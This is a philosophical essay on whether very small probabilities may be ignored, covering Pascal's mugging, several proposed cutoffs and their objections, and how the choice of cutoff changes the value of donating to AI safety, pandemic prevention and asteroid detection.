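Another suggestion is to ignore a risk if nobody could establish whether it had done harm. Lundgren and Stefánsson cite a counterexample by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a substance raises everyone's chance of dying by half a percentage point. Suppose 1,000 people take it and five die as a result. If none of the 1,000 would otherwise have died, the five deaths are easy to detect. If about 100 would have died anyway, the total typically varies by nine or ten through chance alone, so nobody can detect the extra five, even though the substance has killed just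 as many people.

This first complaint matters mainly because the proposals are so far apart. Someone who couldn't choose between 1 in a million and 1.00001 in a million could pick either, and the choice would almost never affect a decision. Choosing between Buffon's number and Monton's would affect decisions more often.

### Eleven chances in a million, or nine

The second complaint applies even if everybody agrees on a number. Suppose the cutoff is 10 in a million, and someone can either save 5,000 lives for certain or take a gamble that will probably save nobody. The table gives the value of four such gambles, in lives.

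| Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds | Expected utility | Naive discounting | Tail discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 in a million | 1 billion | 11,000 | 11,000 | about 1,000 |
| 11 in a million | 1 trillion | 11 million | 11 million | about 1 million |
| 9 in a million | 1 billion | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 in a million | 1 trillion | 9 million | 0 | 0 |

Under naive discounting, lowering the chance of success from 11 to 9 in a million reduces the first gamble's value from 11,000 lives to zero. Tail discounting removes 10 in a million of probability from the top of the ranking, so for a given prize, the value falls smoothly to zero as the chance of success falls to the cutoff. But there is still a sharp divide between 11 in a million, where a large enough prize beats the 5,000 certain lives, and 9 in a million, where no prize does.

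Beckstead and Thomas give a more extreme example, in which one probability is a trillionth of a percent below the cutoff and another is a trillionth of a percent above it. A tail discounter can't judge the lower chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives better than the higher chance of creating just one. For harms, he should prefer the lower chance of 10⁸⁰ miserable lives to the higher chance of one. Beckstead and Thomas don't think anyone can accept that.

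The jump also undermines the purpose of having a cutoff. Someone who thinks it reckless to give up 5,000 lives for a 9 in a million chance will find it hardly less reckless for an 11 in a million chance. Kosonen makes the same point about Monton's figure, since a gamble with a chance of 1 in 2 quadrillion seems no less objectionable than one with a slightly smaller chance. She concludes that no cutoff rules out all the objectionable gambles and only those.

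A defender could answer that everyone who rejects fanaticism has to stop trading somewhere. Beckstead and Thomas would agree. Faced with the devil's offers, a person must refuse one of them, accept them all and almost certainly die that night, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. But refusing an offer doesn't require this jump. Someone who puts a ceiling on utility will also stop trading, because at some point a life ten times as long is worth hardly any more to him. Yet he still values 9 chances in a million of a prize at nine-elevenths as much as 11 chances. The jump is therefore an additional problem for cutoffs.

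*An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, gives a plainer example. Someone choosing between two free missile launchers to deflect an asteroid will prefer a 50% chance of success to 49%, and 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. But if both chances are below the cutoff, she suddenly has no reason to prefer the better launcher. Nobody has explained why rational choice would change at very small probabilities, or said roughly where the change begins. This weakens the possible reply that matter also behaves differently at very small scales, because physicists can do both for matter.

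### One town or the whole country

Lundgren and Stefánsson's own objection is that any acceptable cutoff must depend on the context, including how many people bear the risk. If 100 people each run a lifetime risk of death of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of deaths is 0.01, and ignoring the risk may seem reasonable. Peterson thought nobody doubted that a lifetime risk of 10⁻¹² was negligible, but in a world of 10²⁰ people, the expected number of deaths would be 100 million.

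They then argue that this leads to a dilemma. Suppose that people may ignore a one-in-a-million risk of death if it falls on no more than 1,000 people. A new chemical carries that risk, and 10,000 towns of 1,000 residents each are deciding whether to allow it. In each town, the chance that anyone dies is about 0.1%, so every town ignores the risk and allows the chemical. Ten million people are then at risk, the expected number of deaths is ten, and the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000.

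A national regulator who considered all ten million people would not be allowed to ignore the risk. Lundgren and Stefánsson say she must also consider the long run, including the other chemicals that people will introduce later, and no ordinary person has that information. So a cutoff either lets people ignore a nearly certain death or is impossible to apply. If people may choose the level for themselves, the cutoff gives contradictory answers about the same chemical.

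The first half of the dilemma is hard to answer, for the same reason that Buffon could not easily explain why a man should take a cheap daily pill. The second half is weaker. A regulator can estimate roughly how many people will encounter a chemical, and any serious estimate of its harms requires this anyway. The second half also applies best to those who defend cutoffs as a way of saving effort, which was not Monton's reason. Still, a person who adds up expected deaths doesn't have to choose a level. The 0.001 expected deaths in each of 10,000 towns add up to ten nationally, but a cutoff that treats each town's risk as zero makes the total zero.

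Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defended the practice as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk". Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, replied by clarifying their argument. Applying the cutoff only to risks that people understand well does not escape the dilemma. As the 2020 paper had already pointed out, the problem arises at every level of confidence for which there is a cutoff, so the towns could still go wrong even if they knew the one-in-a-million figure perfectly.

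### A cutoff of one's own

Monton answers the first complaint by saying that the cutoff is subjective within reason. He thinks no single number is right, and that people can find their own by asking what they would do in particular cases. According to Rethink Priorities, Monton would pay $50 to play the St Petersburg game even if every dollar mattered equally to him, and that price corresponds to his cutoff.

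This is partly convincing, because people differ in how they feel about risk and nobody expects a theory of choice to give them all the same attitude. But Monton needs the qualification "within reason", since a person who ignored every chance below one in three would take dangerous risks. So there must be a highest reasonable cutoff, and Peterson's question applies to that number too. Inferring a cutoff from a price is also very imprecise, since each extra dollar halves the cutoff.

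Monton's reason for having a cutoff doesn't support his particular number either. He argues that because people live only once, they should avoid choices that will probably make their lives go badly. Rethink Priorities illustrates this kind of concern with a choice between 990 for certain and a bet that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a million and otherwise loses 10. The bet's expected value is 990.01, but a person who will bet only once has some reason to take the 990. Monton's cutoff is below 1 in 1,000, so he counts the chance of winning in full, and the cutoff gives him no reason to refuse the bet.

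A subjective cutoff still produces a jump, but at a different point for each person. It also makes the third complaint harder to answer. Monton thinks each person should keep the same cutoff in every context, while Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that a sensible cutoff must vary with the number of people at risk. When a chemical threatens a whole town, the residents may also have very different cutoffs, and Monton's view gives the town's council no way to choose among them.

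### Permission to ignore

Nicholas Smith permits people to ignore small probabilities but does not require it, and his threshold can differ from one decision to the next, so he does not have to give a single number. He argues that every rule for a practical activity tolerates some error. If a plan calls for a board 10.5 cm wide, a builder may use one 2 mm wider or narrower, because it will work just as well.

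Rethink Priorities worries that Smith assumes what he needs to prove. A builder can justify a tolerance of 2 mm by the fittings that hold the board. The natural way to justify a tolerance for a probability is by what is at stake. An error of one in a billion makes no practical difference when a dollar is at stake, but it amounts to eight expected deaths when eight billion lives are at stake. If the tolerance shrinks as the stakes grow, the mugger can always overcome it by promising more.

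The jump at the cutoff is less drastic if people are permitted, but not required, to ignore probabilities below it. Suppose the cutoff is between 9 and 11 in a million. A person would have to prefer an 11-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives to saving 5,000 lives for certain, but if the chance were 9 in a million, he could choose either. He would never have to treat a chance of saving a billion lives as worthless. Many people will find this easier to accept, although a tiny change in probability still turns an obligation into an option.

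It does not help the ten million people in the towns, since every council is still allowed to ignore the chemical. It may even make matters worse, because a company could ignore a one-in-a-million chance that an additive kills a customer while counting a one-in-a-million chance that it saves one. Smith would need a further rule to prevent this.

### A vague line

Peterson's own solution was to make the cutoff vague. No exact number of hairs separates a bald man from one who isn't, but there are clear cases of both. If negligible risk is also vague, that explains why people have failed to agree about one in a million, and they should stop looking for a precise figure.

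This is a good reply to the first complaint, but it requires a lot of vagueness. Buffon's and Monton's cutoffs differ by more than eleven powers of ten. By comparison, a full head of hair has about 100,000 hairs, and even if every number from 1,000 to 50,000 were a borderline case of baldness, the largest would be only 50 times the smallest. If the vague region were as wide as the disagreement about cutoffs, the only clearly negligible probabilities would be ones that hardly anybody was arguing about.

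Beckstead and Thomas think vagueness may also help with the jump at the cutoff, because it is vague which long shots are objectionable. The vague cutoff could then coincide with the vague boundary around objectionable long shots, and nobody could complain that the cutoff allows a gamble just as bad as one it excludes. Kosonen agrees that this mitigates the problem somewhat.

But making the cutoff gradual doesn't remove it. Suppose a person gives chances their full weight down to 1 in 10,000, then gradually less, and finally none at all. A large enough prize will make up for a low chance as long as he gives that chance some weight. So there is still either a lowest probability at which a prize could persuade him to give up a sure good, or a highest at which no prize could. If the weight never reaches zero, he is a fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas also note that a smoother version of tail discounting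 wouldn't change their arguments. One can say that the point where the weight reaches zero is vague, but a person facing a mugger still has to decide whether to hand over his wallet.

Making the cutoff vague does not answer the third complaint. Lundgren and Stefánsson posed their dilemma for a cutoff that was vague and varied with the context, and the councils did not go wrong by using too exact a number.

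### Speed limits and voting ages

Many good rules have arbitrary details. People don't become wise enough to vote overnight on their eighteenth birthday, and driving at 31 miles per hour is barely more dangerous than driving at 30. We still have good reasons to set a voting age and a speed limit, and a sharp line makes both easier to follow and enforce.

The comparison works well for public agencies. A regulator with thousands of chemicals to assess can't study each in depth, so she may reasonably announce that she won't investigate lifetime risks below one in a million. Companies then know what to expect, and officials can't bend the rule for friends. Jakob Bernoulli wanted magistrates to set a fixed threshold for moral certainty for much the same reason. A slightly different number would work equally well, and the regulator can make an exception if a small risk turns out to threaten many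 people.

A regulator can defend an exact cutoff because other people rely on her to use a published number, and because the number usually leads to roughly the decisions she would have made after a full study. Neither reason applies to Pascal, because nobody relies on him to use a published number, and a full calculation of expected utility would lead him to pay the mugger. His cutoff also can't have an exception for high stakes, as speed limits do for ambulances, because the mugger's offer would always qualify.

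The range of reasonable choices is also much narrower for speed limits and voting ages than for probability cutoffs. Countries argue about whether people should vote at 16, 18 or 21. If towns disagreed about speed limits by the same factor as Buffon and Monton disagree about the cutoff, one town would allow 60 miles per hour and another about 4 millimetres per year, and we would doubt that they were trying to solve the same problem. Narrowly missing a probability cutoff can also matter far more. A person who turns 18 the day after an election misses one vote, but a chance just below the cutoff is ignored however many lives are at stake, even though a nearly equal chance just above it counts.

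### Risks that would need explaining

One might try to avoid these difficulties by drawing the line with something other than probability. Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* proposes abnormality, meaning how much special explanation an event would need, given a person's evidence. (Nicholas Smith's threshold, by contrast, is a probability.) If a 20-minute bus ride takes longer, there must be some explanation, such as a breakdown or roadworks. If an opponent at poker draws a better hand, no special explanation is needed, even if it feels unlucky.

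The method works like this:

1. Give each possible outcome a rank for abnormality: 0 if it needs no special explanation, then 1, 2 and so on.
2. Ignore every outcome whose rank is above a chosen threshold.
3. Rescale the probabilities of the remaining outcomes and calculate expected utility as usual.

A probability still determines how much an outcome counts, but not whether it counts. Smith uses this to explain a difference that a probability cutoff does not capture. Many people would drive to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend's headache, despite a tiny risk of killing someone on the way. They would not get the same painkillers by entering an innocent person in a lottery in which one marked ticket means death, even if the lottery had so many tickets that it was less likely to kill someone than the drive. A fatal accident would need an explanation, such as failed brakes, but drawing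 the marked ticket would need no more explanation than drawing any other.

Smith says that his theory doesn't have to supply the threshold, which can be an input like a person's utilities. Our judgements about cases such as the mugger can then help us set it. This is close to Monton's method and answers the first complaint about as well as that method does. Zero is the only threshold that stands out, but it would let a person ignore anything that needed a special explanation, including roadworks, which somebody with a train to catch would be foolish to ignore. Any higher threshold requires a choice, and it is hard to say what makes an event rank 3 rather than 4.

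Smith's abnormality criterion handles the jump better than a numerical cutoff does, because it counts the chance of winning a lottery whether 9 or 11 tickets in a million win. But for the same reason it can't limit the price of the St Petersburg game. By Smith's reasoning, 50 tails in a row from a fair coin needs no more explanation than any other sequence, so every prize counts and the expected winnings are infinite again. His theory does let us ignore the mugger's promise, which would need a great deal of explanation if it turned out to be true.

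On Smith's account, "X or Y" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. A death somewhere in the country is therefore as abnormal as a death in the town where it would need the least explanation, so if every town council may ignore the risk, the national regulator may too. This keeps the councils and the regulator consistent, but they can all be wrong, as Smith's own example shows. Twenty supports hold up a damaged roof, which will collapse if any one of them fails. If each has an independent 2% chance of failing, the chance of a collapse is 33%. Yet if each failure would be abnormal enough to ignore, so would the collapse. Smith leaves this problem open, but adds that a probability cutoff has the same problem if one divides the collapse into enough separate outcomes.

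In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) raised three objections to the theory. Smith, whose term "normic" describes risk in the sense of abnormality, answered them in a second paper, *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

Their first objection uses an example from 2020. Two paints for a playground are identical, except that one contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with an extremely unusual condition. If that possibility is abnormal enough to ignore, the theory rates the paints as equal, although one is plainly better. Smith replies that he could accept this result or use ordinary expected utility to break ties. The tie-breaker works for these two paints, but it fails if the dangerous paint costs a penny less, as with the two boats to Dover.

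The second objection is that some abnormal conditions are cheap to treat and dangerous to ignore. Lundgren and Stefánsson mention diabetes, an underactive thyroid, and Lyme disease, which may cause no symptoms at first. Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence, so Lyme disease needs much less explanation after a tick bite. Someone with no bite and no symptoms may ignore it when booking a holiday. That seems right, but less so for medical screening. Many countries test every newborn for an underactive thyroid, which affects roughly 1 in 3,000 and can cause lasting brain damage if untreated. Most affected babies look healthy at birth, so the disease would presumably need a special explanation, but parents who ignored it to avoid a pinprick would be making a bad mistake.

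Finally, Lundgren and Stefánsson object that the theory can allow people to ignore the most severe dangers, such as extreme levels of radon in building materials. Smith replies that a high level wouldn't need special explanation just because the average level is known to be low, although it would after a clean test result. He accepts that the theory may allow some catastrophes to be ignored, and thinks it should. Suppose the road to one of two grocery shops passes some diplomatic buildings. Driving there slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy's car, which could wreck urgent negotiations and lead to nuclear war. Smith thinks a shopper may ignore this risk and go where the groceries are cheaper.

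A shopper choosing between two roads can't reliably calculate whether to avoid the one that carries a tiny extra chance of a war that kills eight billion people. If that extra chance is 10⁻¹⁵, avoiding it is worth about $106 at the US Department of Transportation's rate, and the shopper should take the other road. If it is 10⁻¹⁸, avoiding it is worth about 11 cents, and nobody has evidence that could tell these two probabilities apart.

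### What the evidence can resolve

Rethink Priorities defends a cutoff on the grounds that evidence can't always separate nearby probabilities. A person who measures a board with a ruler marked only in centimetres can't tell whether it is 10.4 or 10.6 cm wide. Similarly, a weather forecaster may be able to distinguish a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. When the evidence can't separate two probabilities, a person may treat them as the same. He may then treat 0.50001 as 0.5, and sometimes a very small probability as zero. Monton also argues that people can't assign precise probabilities to the huge number of remote possibilities, and so should ignore them.

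Making the cutoff depend on the quality of the evidence gives a principled reason for it to vary. Rethink Priorities admits that this only moves the arbitrariness to another choice, because someone still has to decide how poor the evidence must be. For example, if a person is 75% confident that a probability is above some critical value, it is not obvious whether that is uncertain enough to round the probability down. But this question is narrower than the one Buffon and Monton faced.

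Rethink Priorities also has a good reply to the second complaint. It says that the principles of choice are the same on both sides of the cutoff, but that a person can no longer apply them below it. This reply doesn't cover known chances, so it gives no reason to ignore the chance of a fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row, and Rethink Priorities leaves that question open.

The regulator and the town councils will agree if they share the same evidence. If studies have established the one-in-a-million risk, nobody may round it down to zero merely because a town is small. When the evidence is poor, however, people may ignore much larger risks. In Hansson's example with 100 expected deaths, people who had only the death count couldn't distinguish no extra risk from an extra risk of 0.5%. If they rounded that extra risk down to zero, they would be ignoring a risk 50 times as large as Buffon's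 cutoff.

If the evidence can't distinguish a probability of zero from one of 1 in 900 million, it gives no reason to round down to zero. Rethink Priorities considers a missile whose chance of stopping an asteroid from killing everyone lies somewhere in that range. With eight billion lives at stake, the expected number of lives saved is between zero and about nine. Rethink Priorities concludes that we should use a higher figure here, because wrongly giving up a chance to stop the asteroid would be much worse than wasting money on a missile.

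The same reasoning seems to favour paying the mugger. If Pascal wrongly dismisses the promise, he loses 1,000 quadrillion happy days, and if he wrongly believes it, he loses a wallet. Rethink Priorities can reply that the mugger's promise is only one of many remote possibilities. Perhaps a second mugger will offer twice as much to anyone who still has his wallet, and Pascal has no idea which of the two is more likely to keep his promise. That is a sensible reason to refuse, but it depends on remote possibilities both for and against paying, and Pascal could use it without rounding any of them down to zero.

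## How verdicts about AI risk depend on the cutoff

Anyone who gives money to reduce the risk from AI should consider both the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century, meaning human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, and how much their gift lowers that probability. The catastrophe may be fairly likely even though no single donor can do much about it. A donor who ignores probabilities below a cutoff may therefore have to take the danger seriously and still treat her own contribution as worthless.

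### The chance of a catastrophe

The figures philosophers have used are several years old. In 2020 Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years at 1 in 10. In 2021 Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill used 1 in 1,000, which they meant to be very cautious, and Kosonen adopts their number.

Recent estimates are mostly well above 1 in 1,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of a panel of AI experts from May and June 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The chance of extinction must be lower, because few such catastrophes would kill everyone. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) cites an earlier forecasting tournament in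 which experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%.

Other surveys ask about a broader outcome. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with the average answer to a similar question, 50.5%, from an audience at Harvard before an event about AI risk. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

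Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of an AI catastrophe, but applying a cutoff requires only a rough estimate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while sceptical forecasters put it at 0.12%. Even the sceptics' figure is 12 times Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000, the highest that anyone discussed here has proposed for general use since the eighteenth century.

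This comparison and the tables below treat a catastrophe at any time in the century as one outcome. Dividing the century into days and judging each day's risk separately would let a person ignore even a very large risk, as with the asteroid.

### What a billion dollars buys

Kosonen combines the risk of 1 in 1,000 with another assumption from Greaves and MacAskill, that spending $1 billion on AI safety would remove at least 1% of the risk. The change in the chance of a catastrophe is then

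0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.

She assumes that smaller sums have proportionally smaller effects. A gift of $10,000 is one hundred-thousandth of a billion dollars, so it lowers the chance by 1 in 10 billion (10⁻¹⁰). A gift of $100 lowers it by 1 in a trillion (10⁻¹²).

If a change of 10⁻⁵ in probability costs $1 billion, a change equal to the cutoff t costs t × $100 trillion. The last column shows this amount, which is the smallest contribution a person with that cutoff can count.

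| Cutoff | Risk this century (10⁻³) | $1 billion programme (10⁻⁵) | $10,000 gift (10⁻¹⁰) | $100 gift (10⁻¹²) | Smallest contribution that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | Counts | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | $10 billion |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | Counts | Counts | Ignored | Ignored | $691 million |
| 10⁻⁶ (Borel, human scale) | Counts | Counts | Ignored | Ignored | $100 million |
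| 10⁻⁹ (Tarsney, for one life) | Counts | Counts | Ignored | Ignored | $100,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ (Borel, terrestrial scale) | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | 10 cents |
| 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ (Monton) | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | 5 cents |

The AI risk itself counts at every cutoff. The billion-dollar programme's chance of making a difference is ten times too small for Buffon's cutoff, but just above Condorcet's. A donor who gives $10,000 has to ignore the chance that her gift makes a difference if the cutoff is one in a billion, but not if it is 10⁻¹⁵, where even 10 cents would count. So two people who agree completely about AI can disagree about whether a donation is worth anything because one follows Monton and the other prefers a cutoff of one in a billion.

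A government that used Buffon's cutoff would value the billion-dollar programme at zero. But if a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the programme would save 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. The US Department of Transportation is willing to pay about a thousand times as much to prevent a death on the road.

Tarsney's row needs a correction because his cutoff varies with the donor's alternatives and her uncertainty. On Kosonen's numbers, her $10,000 could instead save about 2.5 lives by buying bed nets to prevent malaria. By Tarsney's rule of thumb, the limit is then 2.5 divided by the width, in lives, of her uncertainty about the value of the rest of the world. If that uncertainty spans more than about 25 billion lives, the 10⁻¹⁰ probability for her gift to AI safety is above the limit, and she may be required to prefer that gift. If the uncertainty is narrower,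 she is free to choose either charity. The answer is the same for a $100 donor, because her probability of making a difference and the number of bed nets she can buy are both a hundredth as large.

### If the risk is lower, or higher

The next table gives the highest of the six cutoffs at which each item still counts, for four levels of risk. It keeps the assumption that $1 billion removes 1% of whatever risk there is.

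| | Risk of 1 in 10 | Risk of 1 in 1,000 | Risk of 1 in 10,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk itself | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 (exactly equal) | 1 in 144,768 |
| $1 billion programme | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 144,768 | 10⁻⁶ (exactly equal) | 10⁻⁹ |
| $10,000 gift | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| $100 gift | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ |

If the risk is ten times lower, it equals Buffon's cutoff, and he would ignore it because he dropped probabilities equal to his cutoff as well as smaller ones. If it is a hundred times lower, it falls below his cutoff but stays above Condorcet's. The programme drops below Condorcet's cutoff in both cases. Nothing changes for either donor, because the probabilities for their gifts stay between one in a billion and 10⁻¹⁵ even when divided by a hundred.

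Raising the estimated risk makes more difference. At 1%, the billion-dollar programme reaches Buffon's cutoff and the $10,000 gift reaches one in a billion. Most recent estimates are above 1%, so a $10,000 donor might well pass a test using them that she fails using Kosonen's cautious figures.

### How uncertain the effect of money is

Nobody knows whether $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk, or whether smaller sums would have a proportional effect. Donations might have little effect until they can pay for a whole research team, although a small gift would then have a small chance of completing the budget. Or the best projects might get funded first, so that later gifts achieve less.

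In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Sempere (2026) published an estimate he had made a few years earlier. He guessed that people working on AI safety had so far reduced existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points. He then estimated how many such people there were (300 to 10,000), how long they had worked and what they cost. From these figures, he estimated that a reduction of 0.01 percentage points costs between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion. Kosonen's figures imply that the same reduction costs $10 billion.

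Sempere estimates that a $10,000 gift changes the risk by between 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ (just under one in a billion) and about 6 × 10⁻⁷ (about 600 in a billion). His method gives the average effect of all the money spent so far, and the next dollar may have less effect. SoGive, the charity adviser that commissioned the work, also doubted several of his inputs.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, is far less optimistic about what money can do, although he starts from a higher risk. In his baseline case the risk is 1%, spending could remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. A second year's GDP would remove half of what was left, and so on, so his model has diminishing returns. With a US GDP of about $29 trillion, the first $1 billion lowers the risk by

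0.5% × ln 2 × (1 billion ÷ 29 trillion) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 8 million.

That is about an eightieth of Kosonen's figure, and it is below a cutoff of one in a million. Yet Jones calculates that the best policy in this case would be to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even if future generations don't matter. The full spending would lower the risk by about a third of a percentage point, more than 30 times Buffon's cutoff. So a finance minister with a cutoff of one in a million would approve the plan as a whole, but would reject it if she considered it a billion dollars at a time.

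A person can also give years of work instead of money. Hazem, a student who wanted to know whether to go into AI safety, found that nobody had measured how much the research helps. Hazem assumed that each doubling of all the research done so far would remove 5% of the risk. A new graduate would add about 1.7 years of average-quality research to a total of roughly 15,000, and 30% of that contribution would not have happened otherwise. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, this career lowers it by

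0.001 × 0.05 × log₂(1 + 1.7/15,000) × 0.3 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹,

or about 1 in 400 million. That is enough to pass a cutoff of one in a billion, though not one in a million. A forecaster later pointed out that Hazem had credited a forecasting group with two forecasts it never made. Hazem now offers the numbers only as an illustration, so the graduate shouldn't rely on a margin as small as 2.5.

The effect could also be negative. In a comment on Hazem's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the hard part of working on AI is doing more good than harm. He worried, for example, about researchers who give people false hope by exaggerating their progress. Another commenter thought that much past safety research had sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell.

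This raises a problem for anyone with a cutoff, because the figures above are net changes. Suppose a programme has an 11 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 9 in 100,000 chance of causing one. The net change is 2 in 100,000, which is below Buffon's cutoff. But if Buffon considers the two chances separately, he has to count the benefit in full and ignore the harm, which makes the programme look more than five times as good as it is.

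### Pandemics and asteroids

Kosonen does the same calculation for pandemics and asteroids. For pandemics, Kosonen assumes that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would remove 1% of the risk. For asteroids, the calculation rests on the assumptions that finding every remaining asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide would cost $1.2 billion, and that finding one on a collision course would reduce the chance of extinction by 5%.

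| | Risk of extinction this century | Cost of programme | Change from programme | Change from $10,000 | Change from $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹² |
| Pandemics | 1 in 22,000 | $250 billion | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Remaining large asteroids | 1 in 15 billion | $1.2 billion | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

(The AI figure covers catastrophes at least as bad as extinction.)

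On these estimates, the probability that a $100 gift to AI safety makes a difference is 2,000 times Monton's cutoff of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, while the probability for a $100 gift to pandemic prevention is below the cutoff. A person who gives $10,000 to pandemic prevention may take the chance of making a difference into account, but not if she gives it in a hundred instalments of $100 and considers each one separately. For asteroids, the probability is below the cutoff even for a $10,000 gift.

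Asteroid detection used to be more cost-effective. NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which searched for asteroids on a path towards the Earth, is estimated to have lowered the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 2,000 trillion for every $100 spent. That is 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, exactly Monton's cutoff. Kosonen calls the match a coincidence, and it must be one, since Monton was thinking about coin tosses. Under this cutoff, a taxpayer who had contributed $99 would have had to ignore her share of the reduction in risk, but could have counted it if she had contributed $2 more.

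The survey's success made further work less valuable. Astronomers have now found nearly all the largest asteroids, so a complete search for the rest would change the risk of extinction by only about 3 in a trillion. Anyone with a cutoff of one in a billion would ignore that, even when deciding for the whole world. The billion-dollar AI programme costs slightly less than the search would and changes the risk by 3 million times as much. People who think of asteroid detection as prudent and AI safety as a long shot are therefore wrong about which is more likely to prevent extinction, at least on these estimates.

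### Extinction in the middle of the ranking

Kosonen thinks that ignoring small probabilities gives us no reason to stop worrying about the far future, and two of her arguments would make the choice of cutoff much less important. One depends on how a person applies the cutoff. The tables compare each probability with the cutoff directly. Tail discounting instead ranks outcomes from worst to best and removes a slice of probability from each end. It can give different results because extinction may not be at either end.

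Suppose there is a 1% chance that the future will be worse than extinction, a 0.1% chance of extinction, and a 98.9% chance of something better. With Buffon's cutoff, tail discounting removes the worst outcomes, up to a total probability of 1 in 10,000. These are all worse than extinction, so the whole 0.1% chance of extinction remains. A $100 gift that moves a probability of one in a trillion from extinction to a good future therefore counts, although that probability is 100 million times smaller than the cutoff.

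Kosonen argues that futures better and worse than extinction are both likely enough for this to work. The suffering of people and animals may already outweigh their happiness, and if that continues, the future would be worse than extinction. Technology may instead make life much better. Under Buffon's cutoff, each possibility needs a probability of only 1 in 10,000.

The gift can count even if nothing is worse than extinction, because the rule then removes only a tenth of the 0.1% chance and the gift reduces the rest. Extinction disappears from the calculation only if the combined probability of extinction and anything worse is no greater than the cutoff. At Buffon's cutoff, an extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 could disappear, but the risk from AI would not disappear on any recent estimate.

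Tail discounting might still make the gift less valuable by removing the best futures, in which people settle other planets or create vast numbers of digital minds. Kosonen therefore calculates that $10,000 spent on AI safety needs 2.5 ÷ 10⁻¹⁰, or 25 billion, future lives to beat the 2.5 lives it could save through bed nets. If 11 billion people live at any one time, for 80 years each, humanity needs to last about 182 years beyond the next hundred. Allowing for the chance that it doesn't get through the first hundred, its expected lifespan would be about 265 years, which doesn't require space travel. With a risk of 1 in 100,000, humanity would need to last about 18,000 years beyond the next hundred. That is still short for a species, though it is harder to be confident about.

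The main objection, which Kosonen raises in a footnote, is that tail discounting now fails to do what people wanted from a cutoff. A donor who uses tail discounting must give up 2.5 lives for a chance of 1 in 10 billion, just as Pascal must hand over his wallet if he already expects a splendid afterlife. If she adopted the rule to avoid such choices, what it implies about AI gives her a reason to look for another.

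One alternative is to rank the differences a gift makes compared with doing nothing and remove a slice from each end of that ranking. The gift's best result, preventing extinction, has a probability of only 10⁻¹⁰, so a donor with a cutoff of one in a billion ignores it, as in the first table. This rule has its own problems, but it fits the motive for having a cutoff much better.

### Many small contributions

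Kosonen's other argument is meant to work against this alternative too. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, she discussed longtermism, the view that in the most important decisions the effects on the far future matter most. She said that the strongest argument against it from small probabilities is that one person is too unlikely to make a difference. She replied that people shouldn't consider their own chance of making a difference by itself.

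Suppose an asteroid will almost certainly destroy the Earth unless somebody stops it. A million people each have a launcher with a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting the asteroid, and firing one costs a few dollars. If all of them fire, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%.

But if they all use Buffon's cutoff, each ignores the chance of a hit, keeps the few dollars and dies. The philosopher Derek Parfit called such cases each-we dilemmas, because each person does better by a theory's standards while together they do worse.

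Kosonen concludes that anyone who accepts a cutoff must decide whether people should take account of what others can do. If so, donors to AI safety should consider what they can achieve together, which is large enough to count. If people should instead consider only their own chances, ignoring small probabilities leads a million people to let the asteroid hit. She thinks this would make the cutoff theory much less plausible, along with any argument against longtermism that relies on it.

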